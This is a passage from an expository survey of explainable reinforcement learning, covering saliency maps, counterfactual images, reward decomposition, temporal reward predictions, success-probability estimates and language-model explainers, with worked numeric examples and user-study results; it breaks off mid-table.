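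*State trajectory abstraction and visualization method for explainability in reinforcement learning*, an earlier workshop version by Takagi, Tabalba and Leigh, describes the intended readers as people who know a task well but lack training in machine learning. The nine participants, however, knew computing, and none had ever played three of the five games.

### Marking the parts of an image that affect the choice

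A saliency map shows which parts of the image affect the agent's output, information that no clip contains. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small part of the image, such as the ball, and measuring how much the output changes.

The program first makes a blurred copy B of the image I. It then mixes the two around a chosen point:

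I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

M is a mask whose values are highest at the chosen point and close to 0 far away, so only the area around that point is blurred. Greydanus and colleagues chose to blur the area rather than cover it with a grey square because a square adds its own edges and colours. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes another method that covers the image with many random masks.

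Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in the outputs that their agents used to choose actions. Towers gives a version for Q-values, where the score for the point (i, j) adds up the squared changes for all actions a:

S(i, j) = ½ Σ [Q(I, a) − Q(I′, a)]²

In a game with two actions, "left" might have a Q-value of 4 and "right" a Q-value of 8. If blurring the ball changes these to 5 and 6, the ball scores ½ × (1² + 2²) = 2.5. Blurring an empty corner changes neither value, so the corner scores 0. The program repeats this across the image, usually at every fifth pixel to save time, and colours the high-scoring areas.

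Older methods, which add up the changes for all actions, can mark things that have nothing to do with the choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the best move is a bishop move that traps two enemy pieces. White's queen plays no part in the plan, but these methods mark it as important because a queen is so valuable that removing it lowers the value of every move.

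Their method, SARFA, corrects for this in two ways. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much of its share the chosen move loses when a piece disappears:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Δp = P(s, chosen move) − P(s′, chosen move)

Here s is the original position and s′ is the position without the piece. Suppose three moves have Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent picks the first. Removing the queen lowers each value by 2, to 1, 0 and −1. Each move's share stays the same, so Δp is 0. Removing a knight that protects the bishop lowers only the first value, from 3 to 1. The chosen move's share falls from 0.67 to 0.21, so Δp is about 0.45. The squared-change formula would give the queen 6 and the knight 2, which ranks them in the wrong order for explaining this move.

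SARFA's second correction deals with pieces whose removal mainly affects other moves. A black pawn in the same chess position is an example: taking it away makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the one the agent chose. SARFA calculates the shares again without the chosen move and measures how far they shift, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, D. It then combines the two results:

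K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A large shift among the other moves makes K small, which lowers the score. Nothing shifts for the knight, so K is 1 and its score is about 0.62, compared with 0 for the queen.

In the chess test, players solved 72.41% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, compared with 56.67% without a map and 40.84% with maps based on Greydanus's measure. However, the maps explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a very strong chess program, so a good map was also a hint to the solution. The test shows that SARFA marks pieces relevant to a good move, but not that people who see the map understand the program better. The players were also already strong enough to know what to do with a marked piece.

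### Changing the image until the agent acts differently

A saliency map can mark a ghost without showing whether the agent is avoiding it or chasing it. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) presents a counterfactual explanation as a picture, by altering a game image until the agent would act differently. In one example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. The agent could be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it may not have found the route. In the altered image, the ghost is gone and Pac-Man heads straight for the pill, which suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

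To do this, the researchers borrowed a technique for turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. They sort a large number of game images by the action the agent takes in each, without labelling any objects, then train a neural network to turn images from one group into images from another. A second network checks that the altered image looks like a real image from the game and belongs to the group for the new action. Changing the image back also has to restore the original, which discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

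The second network only approximates the agent's choices, so it can assign the intended action to an altered image that doesn't change what the agent does. For three Pac-Man agents, between 46% and 59% of the altered images led to the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method. About half of the new method's images therefore misrepresented what the agent would do.

People still learned something from them. Huber and colleagues trained the three agents with different rewards: the game's normal points, a reward only for eating power pills, and a small reward for every step survived. They recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 81. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose five important moments for each agent, and everyone saw these along with the action the agent took in each. One group saw nothing else, while the other two could also move a slider to turn each image into an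 altered version. Participants then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and could score up to 3 points.

| What the group saw | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Important moments only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Moments with images altered by the older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Moments with images altered by GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The group with the new method did significantly better than both other groups. But they were no better at choosing which agent should play for points and which for survival, and no more satisfied with what they had seen. Some complained about visual flaws in the altered images.

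Huber and colleagues think choosing between the agents required knowledge of the game. The agent rewarded for survival lasted about 6,490 steps on average and scored only 944 points, while the agent trained on normal points scored 2,036 in about 708 steps, because eating ghosts earns so many points. People often assume instead that a player who survives longer will score more. The pictures helped people see what each agent was trying to do, but not whether that was a good way to play.

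### Seeing what an agent does without knowing why

The main objection to showing behaviour is that viewers have to work out the agent's reasons themselves, and may attribute their own to it. One participant in Amir and Amir's study justified a choice of agent with "He went the way I would have."

The same behaviour can also have very different causes. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy a skilled game-playing program. For some agents, a few pixels added at the top of each image revealed the program's likely next move. The others saw random values there and had to learn from the game itself. All scored at least as well as typical human players, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

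Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. From the clips alone, 48% thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy, while 36% chose the other. After watching the same clips with saliency maps, 26% chose the agent with the hints and 58% chose the other. Everyone saw the plain clips first, so watching a second time may have helped them judge, but students who changed their minds generally cited the marked pixels.

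This is a serious problem for clips, because an agent that relies on hints will probably fail as soon as they disappear, and a viewer couldn't tell that from any recording made with the hints in place. HIGHLIGHTS would not solve the problem, because it selects from what the agent has done. It can show an important moment but not that the agent got through it for the wrong reason.

Saliency maps narrow down the possible reasons, but viewers still have to interpret them. In Pong, a simple tennis game, Greydanus and colleagues first thought that their agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. The map showed that while the agent lined up this shot, its output depended almost entirely on its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that beat this predictable opponent. That explanation is plausible,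 but working it out from a few coloured areas required knowledge of the game and its opponent. Other researchers have since questioned whether saliency maps reflect what drives an agent's choices.

The objection matters less when people don't need to know why an agent acts as it does. Amir and Amir wanted to help people choose between agents or decide when to take over from one, and their participants could often tell which agent was better without knowing how it made decisions. But in Huber's study, participants who saw only well-chosen moments averaged just 0.80 out of 3 on questions about what an agent was trying to achieve, although they saw still images, and moving clips might have helped more.

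HIGHLIGHTS already has some of the missing information. It must calculate the agent's expected reward from each action to choose which moments to show, but it leaves those estimates out of the video.

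## The case for putting the agent's own value estimates in everyday terms

Many agents choose actions by comparing Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS leaves out of its videos. An explanation built from these values starts with the comparison that produced the choice, whereas people who watch a clip have to guess at it. The agent has also already computed much of what the explanation needs, so nobody has to draw a diagram of causes or record players.

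Q-values are measured in points from a reward scheme that the designer made up. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, give the example of a robot that explains a left turn by its Q-value of −0.181. That may be the highest value of any available action, but it means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the robot earns points. The number has to be translated into something people recognize, such as which rewards the agent expects, when it expects them, or how likely it is to finish the task.

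### Splitting the value by source of reward

In a racing game, an agent may swerve to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash, and its Q-value for swerving is a single number either way. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues keep the sources of reward apart. The agent learns one value for each source c, and these add up to the usual Q-value:

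Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Many reward schemes already have such parts. The reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the sum, but with reward decomposition it receives each part separately.

The program can then compare two actions source by source. Suppose a spacecraft can take action A or action B, and A's values differ from B's as follows:

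| Source of reward | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|
| Safe landing | +5 |
| Legs touching the ground | +2 |
| Fuel | −3 |
| Tilt | −1 |

The total is +3, so the agent prefers A. Four differences are easy to take in, but ten or more may not be. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages together. The program finds it in three steps:

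1. It adds up the disadvantages: d = 3 + 1 = 4.
2. It adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed d. Landing is enough, because 5 > 4.
3. It looks for the disadvantages that make these advantages necessary. To do so, it takes the smallest advantage out of the chosen set and finds the fewest disadvantages that exceed what remains, preferring larger ones. Without landing nothing remains, so fuel is enough, because 3 > 0.

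The explanation is that A is better for landing, although it uses more fuel. It leaves out leg contact and tilt. But the method can't always shorten the list. If the advantage on landing were only 3.5, the program would also need leg contact to exceed 4. Taking leg contact out would leave 3.5, and only fuel and tilt together exceed that, so the explanation would include all four sources.

The separate values also have to be right, and an obvious way of learning them goes wrong. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains the value for each source as if that source were the only one. Suppose the robot in the corridor learned a separate value for each coin in this way, with γ at 0.9. On square 4, its values would be:

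| Step from square 4 | Ten-point coin | Four-point coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.1 | 3.24 | 11.34 |
| Right | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot would step left, away from the ten-point coin beside it, because the total for "left" counts both coins even though the game ends when it reaches one. On square 3 the same calculation favours going right, so the robot would walk back and forth and never reach either coin.

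Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ that is best overall in the next state, and update the value for every source with that same action:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

From square 3, the best action overall is to go right, so the four-point coin adds nothing to the value of stepping left from square 4. That value falls to 8.1, and the robot takes the ten-point coin. The researchers proved that this method reaches the correct value for every source when the agent keeps its values in a table. For neural networks, they relied on tests. In a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, their agent's values came very close to the correct ones. The HRA agent stood below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its estimates for the other moves included gold it would never collect.

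Their most useful finding came from Lunar Lander, where they split the reward into eight parts. Four were for crashing, landing safely and using the two kinds of engine. The other four were for the craft's angle, leg contact, speed and distance from the pad. These were shaping rewards, small rewards that designers add to guide learning. Close to the ground, the minimal explanations consisted mainly of speed and distance, even though avoiding a crash should matter most there. The rewards for the real task hardly affected the agent's decisions. A video would not have revealed this, because the craft landed safely.

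The designer has to supply a separate, named reward for each source while the agent trains, which in Lunar Lander meant changing the simulator. Kim and colleagues have since used a language model to split the code of a reward function into named parts. The reader also has to understand the names. Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote for people who build agents, while Anderson and colleagues tried reward bars on non-experts. Saulières, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other methods.

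Some tasks have only one kind of reward, so the Q-value can't be split by reward type. In Go, for example, an agent may receive a reward only for winning, and a chart with a single bar explains no more than the Q-value itself.

### Splitting the value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by when the agent expects each reward, which requires no names. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, predicts each of the next N rewards separately and adds one number for everything later:

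Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γ^(N−1) E[r_(N−1)] + everything later

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and E stands for the expected value.

This can separate two actions with the same Q-value. Suppose the far coin in the corridor were worth 16 points and γ were 0.5. From square 2, stepping left would be worth 4, and stepping right would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4. With N at 3, the predictions would be:

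| Action | This step | Next step | The step after | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot expects one reward immediately and the other after two steps. Dividing the later reward's discounted value of 4 by 0.25 also shows that the reward is 16 points.

Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly down past four one-point coins or up to a four-point treasure chest. With γ at 0.95, flying down has a Q-value of 3.52 and flying up 3.26. The predicted discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up. With these predictions, one can explain that both routes bring the same number of points, but the drone prefers to fly down because the points come sooner.

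The agent's network needs N + 1 outputs for each action instead of one, and it learns them much as it would learn a Q-value. In the original corridor, with a ten-point coin and γ at 0.9, the predictions for stepping right from square 4 are 10, 0 and 0. When the robot steps from square 3 to square 4, the program shifts these predictions one place later, multiplies them by 0.9 and puts the reward for that step, which is 0, in front. This makes the target for square 3 0, 9 and 0.

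Towers and colleagues added this ability to existing Atari agents by using each one as a teacher for a new agent with the extra outputs. Training ran about 10% slower than usual, but the new agents scored at least as well as their teachers. In Breakout, for example, one averaged 399 points, compared with its teacher's 387. The new agents' Q-values were close to their teachers' but not identical, so the predictions describe the new agents and may not be exactly right for the teachers.

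Each explanation is a chart of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps. In one Space Invaders chart, the expected reward rises every eight or nine steps, and in one Breakout chart it rises about every 15. These agents train on rewards capped at one point, so the height of a bar can represent the agent's confidence that it will receive a reward at that step. Further ahead, the peaks become lower and wider because the agent is less sure of the timing. The method can also produce a saliency map for a single future reward. In Breakout, the reward expected at the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the reward expected 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks.

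These charts are hard to read without training. A reader has to know what a time step is, and that a bar shows a probability only because of the cap on rewards. Towers and colleagues explain the regular peaks from their knowledge of the games, in which a player can shoot an alien or break a brick only every so often. Another chart compares firing with doing nothing in Seaquest, a submarine game. The difference spikes once upwards and once downwards, then disappears. A reader would need to know the game to conclude, as the researchers do, that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later and get the same reward slightly late.

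The cap on rewards also hides information. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet and eating a ghost both count as one point, so a peak in the chart does not show which one the agent expects. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with reward decomposition, which would separate the two, but someone would have to name each type of reward.

The designer only has to choose how far ahead to predict and whether to group the steps. Six groups of five steps cover the same period as 30 single steps and need fewer outputs, but they show less precisely when a reward will come. Having so few choices saves expert work in making the explanation, but reading it still takes expertise. Towers describes the charts as suitable for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning, and uses a language model to summarize the predictions for everyone else.

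### Turning the value into a chance of success

Percentages need less explanation. Cruz and colleagues want a robot to be able to say that it went left because going left gives it a 73.6% chance of reaching its goal. They propose three ways to calculate this chance, which differ in how much the program has to store.

The memory-based method counts. For each action in each state, the program records how many times the robot has taken it, T_t, and how many of those times belonged to a run that reached the goal, T_s:

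P = T_s / T_t

If the robot has turned left at a certain door 50 times and gone on to reach the table 40 of those times, the estimated chance of success is 40/50, or 80%. This figure comes directly from experience, but it includes failures from early in training, so it can be too low for the trained robot. The program also needs an entry for every action in every state, which is impractical when the states are camera images.

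The learning-based method estimates the chance in the same way as a Q-value, in a second table or network:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The signal φ is 1 when a step completes the task and 0 otherwise. If the estimate is 0.6 and α is 0.5, a step that completes the task raises the estimate to 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.6) = 0.8. The formula has no discount factor, so a goal doesn't seem less likely just because it is further away.

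The introspection-based method stores nothing extra and converts the Q-value directly:

P ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q(s, a) / R) + 1

R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1. One robot had a Q-value of 0.621 for moving right. If R is 1, the base-10 logarithm of 0.621 is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897. The robot can then say that moving right has an 89.7% chance of reaching the table.

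Cruz and colleagues found that both of the less resource-intensive estimates were very similar to the counts in their simulated robot tasks. That is good evidence for those tasks, but the reasoning behind the introspection formula is weak. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) explain in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* that if the only reward comes at the end, n steps away, the Q-value is roughly R × γⁿ, so the logarithm measures how far away the goal is. The halving and the added 1 are there to bring the results into a plausible range.

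The corridor shows how the formula can mislead. Stepping right from square 2 always leads to the ten-point coin, so the chance of success is 100%. With γ at 0.9, the Q-value is 8.1 and the formula gives 95%. With γ at 0.5, the Q-value is 2.5 and the formula gives 70%, although only the discount has changed. A lay reader would take 70% to mean that the robot fails three times in ten.

Negative Q-values cause another problem because they have no logarithm. Schroeter and colleagues trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox and rescaled its Q-values so that the highest one seen in each state came close to the full reward. The drone could then report a 97% chance of success for moving left and 88% for moving right. But the best action gets a high percentage even if all the original values were poor, so, as the researchers acknowledge, a drone that has failed to learn the task might still report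 high chances of success.

The designer has to define success, name the actions, write a sentence pattern and, for the introspection method, supply the size of the final reward. This is much less work than naming every source of reward. The approach is better suited to a robot that has to reach a table than to an agent that has to balance several aims, because the definition of "success" for that agent must cover all of them.

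The trial in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* began with 228 people recruited online and excluded those who finished in under five minutes, leaving 183. Participants saw eight actions in four settings: a robot crossing an island, one moving through rooms, an arm sorting objects, and a real humanoid robot walking to a table. Each action came with a randomly chosen explanation, based either on Q-values or on the chance of success, and participants rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

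| Participants | Q-value explanations | Chance-of-success explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of machine learning (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Much knowledge of machine learning (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The non-experts also preferred explanations that compared two actions over those that gave a figure for only one, by 7.88 to 7.25 when the figure was a chance of success. Experts slightly preferred the explanations that covered only one action.

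The gap of more than five points among non-experts is very large, though the researchers' significance tests compared each kind of explanation only with the midpoint of the scale, not with the other kind. But telling someone that a robot moved east "because it has a Q-value of -0.411" is hardly better than telling them nothing. Participants also didn't have to predict what the robot would do and couldn't check the percentages, so they might have given the same ratings to wrong figures.

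### Comparing two routes in words

If a robot reports a 40% chance of success for going up and 90% for going down, people still don't know what is wrong with going up. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) address this by naming the source of the trouble, such as stairs the robot might fall down. People can then block off the stairs, which they wouldn't know to do from the percentages alone.

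Their method leaves the agent as it is and trains a separate network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. The predictors learn from the same moves as the agent but don't affect what it does. The one for stairs receives only the rewards and penalties that come from stairs, and treats them all as positive:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The result measures how strongly a source attracts or repels the agent at each point. The number is high near the stairs and low far from them.

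Suppose someone asks why the robot didn't go up. The program answers in four steps:

1. It simulates the route the robot intends to take.
2. It simulates a second route, in which the robot goes up and then carries on as it normally would.
3. It averages each predictor's values along both routes. The average for stairs might be 0.5 going up and 0.1 going down, while the average for the goal is 0.6 on both.
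4. It leaves out the goal, which makes no difference, and puts the stairs into a sentence pattern.

The answer is that going up risks a fall down the stairs, so going down "feels safer". Whoever wrote the pattern chose the word "feels", since the program has only the two averages.

The influence formula resembles HRA's, because each predictor follows the best route to its own source. This doesn't harm the agent's behaviour, since the predictors don't choose its actions. It is also an advantage over reward decomposition, which may assign no penalty to stairs that the robot passes safely. But an explanation can therefore include a danger that had no effect on the choice. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors to choose an action, the result matched the agent's choice 72% of the time in a simple task and 73% in a harder one. In the simple task, agreement rose above 90% where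 the influences were strongest.

The designer has to name each source of reward, describe what happens there ("fall down stairs") and write the sentence patterns. The program also needs a simulator accurate enough to show where the other route would lead.

The researchers tested the explanations twice. In the first study, 81 people watched a red triangle cross a grid to a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but nobody told participants which ones. They predicted whether the triangle would go up or down, saw the right answer and, in three of the four groups, received an explanation. The researchers chose the dangerous shape in the first round only after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. The same shape stayed dangerous for the next two rounds, and only those two rounds counted.

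| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Influences in words | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the top group and the group with no explanation was statistically significant. The task also favoured the new method, because participants mainly needed to know which shape to avoid and the method's explanations could name it. The groups given numbers or a map had to work it out themselves.

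The second, harder study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent called Jade has to gather materials and make tools to dig up a diamond. Ninety-six people took part, divided into three groups. To stop them from relying on what they knew about Minecraft, the researchers changed the pictures so that trees looked like rocks and zombies looked like ducks. Participants made one prediction before seeing any explanation and another afterwards, in a new situation.

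| Explanation | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Influences in words | 41% | 72% |
| The agent's value for each option | 28% | 28% |
| None | 38% | 34% |

This time the improvement was significant compared with both other groups. People with the new explanations were also significantly better at ranking the influences on the agent by importance. Thirteen of them got both tasks right, and nobody in the other groups did. One explanation was that Jade had chosen to get wood from a sparse forest and would next build a table and a stone pickaxe, whereas in the dense forest it would have had to worry about zombies. These objective measures are stronger evidence than the usefulness ratings in the robot trial. The result also suggests that the agent's value for each option is little help on its own, since the group that received it did no better than before.

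People's opinions of the explanations changed much less than their predictions. Compared with the other groups, people who received the new explanations gave them significantly better ratings only for detail, not for how understandable, useful or trustworthy they were. One participant answered every question correctly but still complained of Jade, "her motivation doesn't make sense to me". Others wanted to know the rules of the game or the agent's overall goal, which the influence predictors don't cover.

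The explanations also took more preparation than is apparent from reading them. Crafter's only negative rewards were for losing health, so the researchers added penalties for making weapons and killing creatures. They also trained 15 influence predictors and edited awkward sentences by hand. The agent learned its own values, but people decided what it would earn points for, what to call each source and how the explanations should sound.

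## The case for using language models in place of experts

Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text, including game rules, engineering manuals and explanations, so they have general knowledge that a new agent's designer would otherwise have to get from a person. Alabdulkarim's team, for example, had to name each source of reward in Crafter and edit awkward sentences by hand. A model that can write about bricks, pumps and ghosts could supply such wording for many agents without an expert for each one.

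*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) shows how much work experts can put into explaining an agent. Its program explains moves in Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into a grid to line up four. The researchers listed concepts, such as blocking an opponent's win or controlling the centre, and labelled game positions with them. Experts wrote templates to turn the concepts into sentences. For another game, Lunar Lander, the researchers needed a different list and different templates.

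Das and colleagues also say that a good concept should belong to human knowledge of the task, relate to the goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "capturing a queen" meets these criteria, but "higher Q-value" does not. A language model therefore has to identify what matters in a task as well as write sentences. Das and colleagues left the use of language models for future work, but other researchers have since used them to choose explanation tools, write the text and label concepts.

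### Choosing and running the tools

Someone with a question about an agent may not know whether a saliency map, a reward chart or a simulation would answer it. In 2025, Kim and colleagues built TalkToAgent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make that choice.

The approach was tried on an agent that controls four water tanks. Two pumps supply the tanks, and water drains from the two upper tanks into the two lower ones. Every 20 seconds the agent sets the voltage of each pump, aiming to keep the lower tanks at target levels. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

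One example question asks what would happen if a simple on-off controller replaced the agent for 200 seconds. The controller would switch each pump between a high and a low voltage, depending on whether the error in a tank's level was below zero. GPT-4.1 fills five roles in answering it, each with its own instructions:

1. The coordinator reads the question along with a description of the tanks. It picks the tool for comparing policies and passes on the times and the rule.
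2. The coder writes the on-off rule as a short program, which the system runs in a simulator.
3. If the program crashes, the debugger reads the error message and advises the coder on how to fix it.
4. Once the program runs, the evaluator checks that the pumps did what the user asked. If they didn't, the debugger and the coder try again, for up to ten attempts.
5. The explainer receives the resulting charts, a guide to reading them and the description of the tanks, and writes a short answer.

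The answer was that the on-off controller would let the first tank drop sharply below its target and make the second overshoot, while the agent kept both steadier. The explainer's instructions describe the model as "an expert in both explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) and process control". An explanation like this would normally need both an RL expert and a domain expert.

Knowledge of language also helps with vague requests. A user can ask why the agent wasn't more conservative, without giving any numbers. The coordinator translates the word into a smoothing factor α, and the program recalculates each pump setting:

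new setting = last new setting + α × (agent's setting − last new setting)

Suppose the agent raised a pump's setting from 4 to 6. The conservative version, with α at 0.3, raises it only to 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6, while an aggressive version, with α at 1.5, raises it to 7. The program then simulates the tanks with the new settings so the user can compare the results.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time with a few examples in its instructions and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. GPT-4.1 also identified the times and other details correctly in every case. Most of the wrong choices involved requests that more than one tool could have handled, such as keeping the same action. In another test of ten requests for new policies,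 adding the debugger reduced both the failures and the number of attempts. Without it, the coder often kept making the same error.

This is good evidence that a language model can choose among five kinds of explanation, although the researchers supplied the questions and real users may ask less clearly. The evidence for the written answers is weaker because the researchers judged those themselves. The wording can also change between runs, even though the charts behind it stay the same.

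TalkToAgent is intended for domain experts. A lay reader probably wouldn't propose an on-off controller, and the answers use terms such as "setpoint" and "settling time". Someone also has to write a description of the tanks and provide a simulator and the reward code. The system could therefore replace an RL expert, but not the engineer who runs the tanks.

### Putting predicted rewards into a sentence

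Towers used GPT-4o to summarize his charts of predicted rewards for a wider audience. He could have written sentence patterns, as Hayes and Shah did, but a language model can adapt to a new game from a couple of examples. He reasoned that GPT-4o's training data would not have included explanations of an agent's predicted rewards, but would have included plenty of other explanations of number sequences.

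He compared three sets of instructions, or prompts, each followed by the agent's 40 predictions:

- The first contains no knowledge of the game. It tells the model that the numbers are an agent's predicted rewards and asks for the pattern in one sentence.
- The second adds the rules. For Breakout, it explains that the agent gets 1 point whenever the ball breaks a brick, so each prediction is the chance of breaking one at that step.
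- The third adds a picture of the game at that moment.

In one Breakout frame, the predictions had a sharp peak a few steps ahead. GPT-4o's summaries, slightly shortened, were:

| Prompt | Summary |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the game | The agent predicts a reward of 1.03 in about 4 steps, then small fluctuations |
| Rules | The agent should break a brick in 3 steps, and is less confident about later steps |
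| Rules and picture | The agent will probably break a brick in 3 steps, and has a low chance of breaking more after that |

Adding the rules to the prompt made the biggest difference. "A reward of 1.03" means little to a lay reader, but "break a brick" is clear, and anyone who has played Breakout could have written the rules. The picture added little here and may have done harm elsewhere. For one Space Invaders frame, the first two prompts put the next hit 2 and 3 steps away, but the prompt with the picture put it at the next step.

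Clearer wording can also hide problems in the numbers. The prediction of 1.03 was slightly too high, since a probability can't exceed 1, but only the first summary shows this. In another Breakout frame, the highest prediction was 0.27, or about one chance in four. With either of the fuller prompts, GPT-4o described the agent as highly confident of breaking a brick, and someone who saw only that sentence couldn't notice the mistake.

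Writing the prompts took expertise. Towers had to ask for a single sentence because GPT-4o's replies were long-winded, and tell it to ignore values near zero, which were mostly noise. He also rounded the predictions to two decimal places and included two sample answers, because without them the replies had little to do with what he wanted. But an RL expert has to work this out only once, after which a new game needs a sentence or two of rules and new sample answers.

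Towers judged the prompts by comparing the summaries for six frames from three games. He concluded that even the first prompt could produce good summaries and that the rules improved them. In his later test with 100 people, however, readers of such summaries identified the agent's goal only 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

### Using the model only to read the question

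*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, published in January 2026, tested three open language models, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral, on turning records of an agent's behaviour into text. All three left out information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. The finished framework therefore uses a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, only to interpret the user's question, and an ordinary program writes the answer.

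One of the agents in the study tilts mobile phone antennas up or down to improve coverage and signal quality. A database holds at least 10,000 steps of its behaviour. If someone asks, "When will you uptilt?", the framework takes five steps:

1. The language model turns the question into a database query, which retrieves every step at which the agent tilted an antenna up.
2. The program replaces each measurement with a level, such as "low" or "high".
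3. It sorts the states into groups of similar ones.
4. In each group, it keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover 70% of the states. It then reports only the measurements that have the same level in all of these combinations.
5. It puts the results into a fixed sentence pattern with "and" and "or".

Suppose a group contains 100 states. In 50 of them, interference, signal quality and tilt are all low. In another 25, interference and signal quality are low but tilt is high. The other 25 are spread over rarer combinations. The first two combinations cover 75% of the group, so the program ignores the rest. The program's explanation is that the agent tilts up when interference and signal quality are both low. It leaves out the current tilt because that differs between the two combinations.

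In two of the four tasks, every combination of levels occurred with at least one action, and Hayes and Shah's method produced no explanation. The new program always produces one because it concentrates on common combinations.

The program can also set the boundaries between levels, so nobody has to write predicates. For each measurement, it trains a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that measurement alone, then uses the tree's split points as the boundaries. When the researchers converted the explanations into rules, the rules with these boundaries matched the agent's actions more often in all four tasks than rules that split each measurement at its median. In Mountain Car, they matched 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the median splits.

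However, boundaries that suit the agent may confuse people who know the task. In the researchers' example, an expert calls signal quality high when it is above 13 decibels, but a boundary at 10 would separate the agent's actions better. An explanation that used 10 could describe the agent more accurately, but the expert would misunderstand the word "high".

The answers are also hard to understand. In the antenna task, they contained about 17 to 21 conditions, and a single condition could cover interference, throughput and three other measurements. Few people outside telecoms could follow that, even in plain words.

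Towers's success with GPT-4o is consistent with the problems these researchers had, because he gave the model 40 rounded numbers at a time, whereas they wanted theirs to describe a large set of records. The three models they rejected were also fairly small, and a stronger one might lose less information. Explanations are easier to check when a program writes them, since the framework can turn its own sentences back into rules. However, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) proposes an automatic check for explanations that language models write.

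### Labelling what the agent sees

In the agents that *LICORICE* describes, one part of the network, g, turns the image into named concepts, and another part, f, chooses an action from those concepts alone:

π(s) = f(g(s))

In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door on a small grid. The agent's 12 concepts include its position, the key's position and whether the door is open. Its action depends only on the 12 concepts, so a person can change "closed" to "open" and see whether the agent acts differently.

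To train g, an earlier method needed labels for every state the agent met. *LICORICE* reduces the number in three ways:

- It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. An agent reaches new situations as it improves, and a designer who spent all the labels at the start would miss them.
- It skips most frames, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.
- It trains several copies of g and asks for labels on the images where they disagree most.

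For a concept such as whether the door is open, disagreement is 1 minus the share of copies that give the most common answer. If three of five copies predict that the door is open and two predict that it is closed, disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, disagreement is 0, and a label would probably do little to improve them.

The researchers first took correct labels from the games' own software, as a stand-in for a person who never makes mistakes. They then used labels from GPT-4o, which can read images as well as text. The last two columns show the agent's reward as a share of the best it could expect:

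| Task | Labels with the earlier method | Labels with *LICORICE* | Reward with correct labels | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
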